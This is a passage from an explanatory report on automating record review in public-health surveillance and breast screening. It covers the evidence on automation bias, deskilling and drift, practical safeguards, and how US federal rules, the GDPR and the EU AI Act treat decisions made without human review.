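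*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found a similar gap in a simulation with 275,900 breast-screening cases. Replacing one of two human readers with AI removed half of the ordinary human readings. But the two readers disagreed more often, which raised the share of cases needing arbitration from 3.3% to 12.3%. The estimated saving in human work was therefore between 30.0% and 44.8%. Simple arithmetic gives 30.0% if an arbitration takes as much work as four ordinary readings, and 44.8% if it takes as much as one.

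Reviewers also agree less often when they no longer see the easy records. If two reviewers agree on 98% of the easy records above and 70% of the difficult ones, they agree on 91% overall. Once the program handles the easy records, they agree on only 70% of what they read. Records that are hard for a program are often hard for people too, as the frequent requests for second reviews in the autism study suggest. A department that measured its reviewers' accuracy before automation should therefore measure it again on the records they now receive.

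### How the mix of records changes people's decisions

Reviewers may also apply the same criteria differently when cases make up a larger share of the records. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave three Swedish radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The radiologists did not know the proportion. They worked in pairs, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

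| | Women with cancer recalled, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Study, without AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Study, with AI | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became more willing to flag an image. The original readers also had more information about each woman, and their decisions had real consequences, which may have contributed.

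The researchers had set up the AI for ordinary screening, and using it moved the radiologists' judgments back towards that standard. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, but detected 16 others for the first time. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. The average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13, although practice may explain some of that, since the AI session always came second.

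In the earlier worked example, 25% of all records were cases, compared with 40% of those in the middle band. If reviewers respond to that difference by counting more borderline records as cases, the published rate could rise without any change in the program, the disease or the written case definition.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence that sorting can work well comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

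*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations were each read by one radiologist instead of two. That is about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction. The reported workload reduction was 44%, so it appears to count readings, not hours. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*).

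A count of detected cancers doesn't show how many the radiologists missed. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

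Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set, but it did not establish that the screening reduced interval cancers. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

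These results are compatible with automation bias, because following a program that is usually right can help more women than it harms, even if radiologists also follow some of its mistakes. Since a radiologist still read every examination, MASAI supports using a score to decide how much human attention a record gets, but it is much weaker support for discarding records unread. Surveillance staff also rarely have anything like the two-year follow-up, since an injury report that a program wrongly rejects may never be seen again.

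### Losing practice

If a program stops working or a case definition changes, staff may have to go back to reading every record, and they may be worse at it than they used to be.

A study by Budzyń and colleagues raised this concern about colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. In the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval: 1.6 to 10.5).

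The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the finding important but lists several reasons for caution. The study was not a randomized comparison, and it isn't clear why some patients were examined without AI after it was introduced. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

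The result is harder to dismiss because more of the later patients were men, who were more likely to have adenomas. Detection should therefore have risen slightly if nothing else had changed. But two short periods aren't enough to tell whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention for a while.

Surveillance reviewers who receive only difficult records may also forget what a typical non-case looks like, and new staff may never learn. The Polish doctors, by contrast, still examined ordinary patients.

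Training in AI has not kept up with its use. CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* reports a survey, published in 2026, of 105 field epidemiology trainees in Canada, Europe and the United States. Two-thirds used AI in their work, but only one in five had been trained in it. They answered in late 2024, so both shares may have grown.

Most of the users wanted help with code rather than with reviewing records. About 91% used AI to fix errors in code, and 75% to write it. The researchers raised the concern that users' judgement might suffer, but the survey did not test this. Respondents wanted practical instruction, including on outbreak detection. A CDC training resource, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs)* (2026), now covers how such programmes can use AI.

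### When mistakes become training data

Suppose a registry's program wrongly suggests a common code for 100 reports of a rare tumour, and reviewers correct only 45 of them. If the registry trains its next program on the finished records, the 55 uncorrected reports will lead it to repeat the old program's mistake. Testing the new program on records reviewed the same way won't reveal the problem. The test of Kentucky's cancer-report model had this weakness, because researchers accepted an earlier model's rejections without reading most of them.

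Zhou and Li trained simple classifiers on 700 patient messages that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 had labelled. Such labels can be unreliable. On the 300 test messages, the kappa for agreement between the model's labels and the corrected ones was only 0.35.

The model also seems to have marked too many messages as urgent. It marked 27% of the 700 messages as needing urgent review, compared with 12% of a different 300 from the same pool after people had corrected the labels. A classifier trained on the 700 would probably learn to call too many messages urgent. The study did not train one on corrected labels for comparison, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost.

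Training the next program only on records that reviewers have read would leave it with few ordinary examples, because nearly all of those records are difficult. The program could then misjudge how common cases are.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in records, disease or practice that makes a classifier less accurate than it was when staff tested it. For example, a hospital might adopt a new form, or doctors might start ordering fewer tests.

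The people using a program may not notice that it performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez cites a study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model found only 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. The model may have been poor from the start, so these results aren't necessarily a sign of drift. Doctors saw one alert at a time, which made the overall error rate hard to see.

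Staff can look for early signs of drift without reading more records by tracking the share of records in each score band, the number of missing fields and the appearance of unfamiliar words, separately for each hospital. A sudden change is worth investigating, though a real outbreak could also cause it. Stable figures are only weak evidence against drift, since the milder disease in the earlier example left the bands the same size.

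A better check is to compare the scores with reviewers' decisions, which already cover every record in the middle band. If 40% of those records used to be counted as cases and reviewers now count 250 of the next 500, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, so either the records or the reviewers have changed.

To find out whether the reviewers' standard or the incoming records have changed, staff can mix some old records into the queue without their original decisions. If reviewers now judge the same records differently, their standard has changed. If they don't, staff should look for a change in the incoming records, then recalibrate the scores or send more records to reviewers until the program can be retrained. Errors in the low and high score bands will still appear only in the audit samples.

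Staff can also track how often reviewers overrule the program, as Sánchez proposes. But a fall in that rate from 8% to 3% could mean that the program has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Having experts read records without seeing the machine's result has the strongest support, mostly from breast screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists did not see the AI's result. Examinations with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9%). This shows that hiding the AI's result is practical in a real screening programme, but the study did not compare hiding it with showing it.

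Another option is to show the program's answer after the reviewer has decided. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction. They changed only a minority of their predictions. That may be because they had already committed to an answer, but the researchers had also told them that the program was right only 68% of the time. Reviewers who decide first lose much of the time that suggestions save, so a department might use this method only for records where an error would be serious.

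Blind double reading, in which neither reviewer sees the other's decision, can catch one person's mistakes. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of a program's errors, both will miss only 4%. But if both see the same wrong suggestion from the machine, they may well make the same mistake, so its answer has to be hidden too. The second reading also uses up some of the hours saved by automated sorting, which is a reason to reserve it for selected records, as MASAI did.

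Seeded test records are records with known answers that staff mix into the ordinary queue and later remove from the count. Staff can measure automation bias directly by attaching a deliberately wrong suggestion to some of them, much as Dratsch and colleagues did in their experiment. Adding easy ones would give reviewers some practice with ordinary records. None of the studies described here tested whether seeding improves later decisions. A small set of seeded records also gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers correct 45% of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 59%.

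Retraining on independently labelled records is the most direct way to stop a program from learning its predecessor's mistakes. Without seeing the program's classifications, reviewers would label a random sample of all records, including those it would classify without human review. The errors found in Kentucky and in the patient messages are good reasons to do this, but neither study compared programs retrained with and without independent labels. Staff should also keep some of the labelled records out of training to test the next program.

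## What laws and agency rules say about decisions without human review

Few laws require a health department to adopt any of these safeguards if it only counts cases. Most of the relevant rules cover research, medical devices or decisions about individuals, and surveillance often fits none of these categories.

### Surveillance and research

In the United States, an ethics board normally has to review federally funded research on people. Since their 2018 revision, the regulations, known as the Common Rule, have treated certain surveillance activities as something other than research. HHS, the US health department, set out three conditions in draft guidance that November:

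- The activity must be public-health surveillance.
- A public-health authority must conduct, support, require or authorize it.
- It must go no further than the authority needs to identify, monitor, assess or investigate outbreaks and other conditions of public-health importance.

The exemption from ethics-board review has no conditions on how individual cases are decided. A health department that counts Lyme disease cases is therefore exempt whether an epidemiologist or a classifier reads the reports.

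An experiment on the same records may still count as research. *Public Health Authority and Surveillance Activities* (2020), from SACHRP, a committee that advises the health secretary, recommends reading the exclusion narrowly and notes that it doesn't cover later research on surveillance data. If the CDC tests a classifier for use in its next autism count, the test is probably part of surveillance. A university study that uses the same records to find out which algorithms work best on medical text is probably research, though it may qualify for a separate exemption.

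The regulations don't specify who decides whether a project is research or public health surveillance, and HHS does not require an ethics board to do so. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Public Health Surveillance Activities* assigns the decision to the university's board anyway, because the two can be hard to tell apart. Elsewhere, the people who want to use a classifier may themselves decide that it needs no ethics review.

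NIH's *Public Health Surveillance Exclusions* says surveillance counts as "not research" only for the purposes of these regulations. Privacy laws can still apply to the records.

### When counting software becomes a medical device

American law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A program that assigns cause-of-death codes to last year's death records does none of these for any patient. Someone could still argue that it is intended to prevent disease, since that is the purpose of most surveillance.

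The European Union defines a medical device similarly, but official guidance states more clearly that software must act for the benefit of individual patients to count as one. Programs that only aggregate population data or support disease registers do not qualify.

Surveillance software could become a medical device if its purpose changed. For example, a hospital might use an algorithm each month to find surgical-site infections for its statistics. If the hospital began using the algorithm to tell surgeons which patients needed treatment that day, the software would be helping to diagnose patients, and medical device law could well apply.

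### The White House memorandum

The main American rules on government AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB). It binds federal agencies and covers AI that others run on their behalf, but not a state health department's own software.

The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including people's rights, access to government services, and health and safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it.

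Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis and risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country, but an agency can rebut that presumption in writing. Public-health surveillance is not one of the listed uses.

For high-impact uses, OMB requires seven practices. The right-hand column suggests how an agency could apply them to a surveillance classifier.

| Required practice | Possible application |
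|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the program on recent records from the places that will use it |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and likely harms, and have someone outside the development team review them |
| Continuing monitoring | Audit records that the program settled alone |
| Training | Teach reviewers about this program's particular errors |
| Human oversight | Give a named official the power to stop automatic decisions |
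| Human review and appeals, where appropriate | Let a person or hospital challenge a harmful decision |
| Public and user feedback, where appropriate | Let reviewers and affected communities report problems |

These practices don't require a person to read every record. OMB asks for oversight "suitable" to the use and accepts that some safety systems must act before anyone could approve the action. It also asks for more control where an error could do more harm, as does the CIOMS guidance on drug safety.

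Agencies had until early April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them and the agency follows the practices where practicable. People should also be able to opt out "when possible". An opt-out would rarely help in surveillance, because people usually don't know that a program is reading their records, and a count that leaves out many people could be misleading.

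The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The CDC's new measure of bloodstream infections appears to be excluded because it applies fixed rules to blood cultures, even though nobody reviews the individual events. The memorandum does cover the machine-learning part of MedCoder, even though people still code some death certificates. Coverage therefore depends on the kind of software, not on whether people review the records.

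### A prevalence count and a telephone call

Suppose the CDC used a classifier to produce the autism count it makes every two years. Officials might use the prevalence figure to plan services, along with budgets, school data and advice from doctors. No child would gain or lose a service because of how the classifier labeled that child's record, so the count would probably not be high-impact.

Using a machine-learning program to decide which infections count towards Medicare's penalties would probably be high-impact under OMB's definition. The program's output could be a principal basis for cutting a hospital's payments, and the definition covers effects on organizations as well as individuals.

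Suppose a federal program reads laboratory reports and flags a named person as having hepatitis A. A nurse then calls the person to ask about contacts who may need preventive treatment. If the nurse calls everyone the program flags, its output is a principal basis for an action that affects people's health and privacy, so this use should count as high-impact.

If the nurse reads the report before deciding whether to call, the agency could argue that her judgement is the principal basis. That argument is reasonable for the reports she reads, but it doesn't cover the ones the program rejected. Nobody reads those, so the program's output is the only basis for not calling the contacts of the people in them. OMB recognizes this kind of risk when it mentions an application that "silently declines to take an action".

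State and local health departments usually make these decisions, and M-25-21 doesn't bind them. It therefore leaves out much of the surveillance work in which a single error can harm someone.

### What agencies have disclosed

Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. HHS publishes its inventory under a 2020 executive order, and CDC counted 103 uses of its own at the end of 2025.

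FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* found that HHS classified two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. Both were identity-checking tools, not surveillance systems. One would verify the identities of adults applying to care for unaccompanied children, and the other was at the Medicare agency. The high-impact share was 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 36% at the Justice Department.

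HHS's low share of high-impact uses may be correct, because a department that mostly summarizes documents and counts cases should have fewer of them than one that decides veterans' benefits. But HHS had also decided that another 13 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that they are. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, questioned whether HHS was using the words "principal basis" to avoid the safeguards, and complained that its justifications were only two sentences long.

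One of the 13 resembles a surveillance classifier. It extracts facts from reports about the safety of children who have left federal care. A similar entry in 2024 said the program would also recommend which reports to prioritize, but the 2025 entry doesn't mention this. If the program only fills in a form, the lower classification may be right. If it still influences which reports staff read first, a mistake could make a child in danger wait longer.

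Outsiders would struggle to tell which is true. According to FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'*, many fields in the inventory were blank, and only one entry indicated where to find a privacy assessment. The entries also had no unique identifiers, so readers can't easily follow a program from one year to the next.

### The CDC's strategy and advice

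CDC's *AI Strategy*, released in March 2026, covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030. Its four aims are to speed up adoption, strengthen governance and public trust, improve data platforms, and train staff. It promises risk-based controls on outside companies' AI and compliance with federal privacy and security law. But it doesn't set a maximum error rate or an audit size, or list the decisions that a person must make.

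The strategy also encourages the CDC to test agentic AI, which can plan and carry out several steps by itself. FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* reports that about a tenth of the agency's AI uses in 2025 were agentic. One was a pilot of OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches many sources and writes a report with citations.

CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* advises state and local agencies that agentic research tools are suitable for summarizing news about an outbreak or comparing state policies, but not for work that needs surveillance databases, identifiable health data, calculated incidence rates or clinical judgement. Under the guidance, an expert should check the result before anyone uses it, and a person should be accountable for the final product.

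This advice would rule out giving a commercial research tool a folder of medical records and asking it for a disease rate, but not using the cancer registries' classifiers, which do a narrower job that staff can test against thousands of coded reports. CDC's *Considerations for Generative AI in Public Health* leaves agencies to define which uses they permit, which they prohibit and what human review they expect.

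Neither guide has the force of law. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *AI in Public Health Data Modernization* (2026), the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the guides will probably help mainly the departments that already have the most resources. A small county office may have nobody who can write an AI policy or audit a classifier.

### Article 22 and Europe's public-health exception

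The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as especially sensitive, but Article 9 allows authorities to use it for public health without consent if a law provides suitable safeguards. It separately allows processing for statistics. The regulation places little restriction on coding causes of death because it doesn't cover data about people who have died, though individual countries may protect that data.

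Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This clearly covers an automatic order telling a named person to stay at home, but not a yearly count, which involves no such decision about anyone.

To justify that order, the authority would first need a law that permits the automated decision and protects the person's rights and interests. Because the program uses health data, Article 22 also requires either the person's explicit consent or a legal basis of "substantial public interest". The ordinary public-health exception is neither of these. A country could still pass a law that meets the stricter test, but an agency couldn't rely on its general power to collect disease reports.

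A telephone call is harder to classify. It may have no legal effect, but a call about HIV or tuberculosis could significantly affect someone's life. The decision to call may count as automated even if a nurse is involved. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score could be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court could reason the same way about a health score that nurses almost always follow, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that some nurses would follow it that often.

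### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act regulates AI according to its purpose. The Act's high-risk list has no general entry for public-health surveillance, but it includes systems that authorities use to decide whether people can receive healthcare services, to triage emergency patients, or to assess the health risk posed by someone entering a country. AI in a medical device can also be high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device.

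Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Like the American memorandum, Article 14 doesn't require them to read every record.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

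The table shows how the three sets of rules apply to several possible uses of machine learning. It assumes that a federal agency runs the American version of each use.

| Use | High-impact under M-25-21? | Covered by Article 22? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly count of a disease | Probably not | No | No |
| Coding causes of death for statistics | Probably not | No | No |
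| Counting infections that affect a hospital's payments | Probably | No, because a hospital is not a natural person | Not listed |
| Alert that a nurse reads before calling someone | Disputed | Disputed | Not listed |
| Automatic order for a named person to isolate | Yes | Yes | Not clearly listed |
| Automatic health-risk decision about a traveller | Yes | Yes, if it significantly affects the traveller | Yes |

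The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that score a traveller's health risk, but it has no obvious entry for a program that orders residents to isolate at home. The GDPR would restrict that decision, but it lacks the AI Act's detailed requirements for testing and oversight.

### What the World Health Organization recommends

*WHO Guidelines on Ethical Issues in Public Health Surveillance* (2017) addresses part of the gap left by research-ethics rules. It says countries have a duty to carry out surveillance and to make sure it is ethical, whether or not it counts as research. People may have to contribute data without giving consent, but authorities should identify the risks beforehand, protect identifiable records, and not share those records with agencies likely to use them against individuals.

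A later WHO report, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021), calls for human control of medical decisions, transparency, accountability and fairness. It supports human review of decisions about individual patients more strongly than it supports having people read every record in a yearly count. Neither document is legally binding.

### Arguments for and against removing the reviewer

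Speed is a good reason to automate when reading causes the delay. It is a weaker reason for overdose deaths, where the delay comes mainly from waiting for an investigation.

Supporters also value consistency. For example, four European hospitals' programs produced identical infection counts from the same data. A program can repeat one error thousands of times, but a repeated error is often easier to measure and correct than the different habits of 25 reviewers, as long as somebody audits the results.

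The case for automation is strongest where there are no experts. If no doctor can read an interview about a death at home, an algorithm's answer may be the only one available. Such places may also have nobody to check the algorithm. A sensible compromise would be to have physicians elsewhere assign causes of death for a random sample of the interviews.

Opponents of decisions without human review worry about accountability, since neither a legislature nor a grieving family can hold a program responsible. An official can take responsibility for the program's decisions without reading every record, but that approval means little if the official has never seen the program's error rates.

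A right to appeal helps correct some errors, but it could also distort infection counts. A hospital that faces a penalty will contest an infection wrongly added to its total, but it has no reason to report one that the software missed. If the health department corrects only the errors that hospitals complain about, infection rates will look too low, so the department should also audit records the software rejected.

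Unequal error rates across groups are a more serious objection. CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems* describes a 2026 commentary by the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten, who argue that AI trained on data shaped by poor access to care can harm groups such as racial minorities and rural residents. They want developers to validate tools in each population. They discuss uses of AI ranging from chatbots to location tracking, so their argument isn't evidence about any particular classifier. However, the autism program missed a larger share of girls than boys.

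Human review can also be less accurate for some groups. The autism network, for example, probably undercounted non-white children. A fair comparison would measure the errors of both human review and automated screening in each group, with larger audit samples for small groups.

Changing the screening software can also break a time series, making a disease seem to rise or fall suddenly. New case definitions can do the same, as happened when reported Lyme disease cases jumped in 2022. If staff have kept the text of old records, they can run a new version of the software on ten years of them in a few days. Having clinicians reread them all would cost far too much.

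### Who should approve a change

If staff in the earlier example raise the lower cutoff from 0.05 to 0.10 to save reading time, the model stays the same, but it rejects more records unread and will probably miss more cases.

OMB requires federal agencies to reassess a high-impact use of AI after a "significant modification", which includes a change in performance or context that makes earlier evaluations misleading. A new screening cutoff could easily qualify. Someone outside the development team must review the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. Each agency chooses that official, but OMB prefers someone accountable for the outcome of the work.

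Under the AI Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the law's requirements. Changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial. A developer could therefore test a range of cutoffs in advance, document it in that assessment, and let staff adjust the cutoff within that range.

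For an ordinary disease count, neither M-25-21 nor the AI Act requires anyone in particular to approve a change to the model. The official responsible for the published figures should approve it, after an independent statistician has compared the old and new versions on the same recent records. Contracts should also bar suppliers from changing the model without telling the department. In an emergency, staff may have to act first, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did when it sent every suspected COVID-19 case to a person, and the official can review the change afterwards.

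### What to publish with the figures

OMB requires federal agencies to publish their inventories and summaries of their waivers. In its advice on agentic tools, the CDC recommends disclosing the use of generative AI in public-facing or significant work. But someone looking up a county's disease rate is unlikely to check a federal spreadsheet for how a classifier affected it.

A short note beside the rate would be more useful. For the earlier example with 10,000 records, it could read:

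A program rejected 6,000 records and counted 1,500 as cases. Staff read the other 2,500, plus random samples of 300 rejected records and 300 counted cases. They found 9 missed cases in the first sample and 12 false ones in the second. The department therefore estimates 2,620 cases (95% interval: about 2,500 to 2,740), compared with 2,500 before correction.

The note should also give the program's version, the date of its last change, and the results of running the old and new versions on the same records. A linked page could give error rates by place and population group, the department's reasons for choosing its reference standard, and the name of the office responsible for the figures.

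The department may have good reason to keep some details private. If hospitals lose money for reported infections, publishing the exact cutoff and the terms that raise a score could help staff write notes that score below the cutoff. An independent reviewer should still see those details, and the public should see the error rates.
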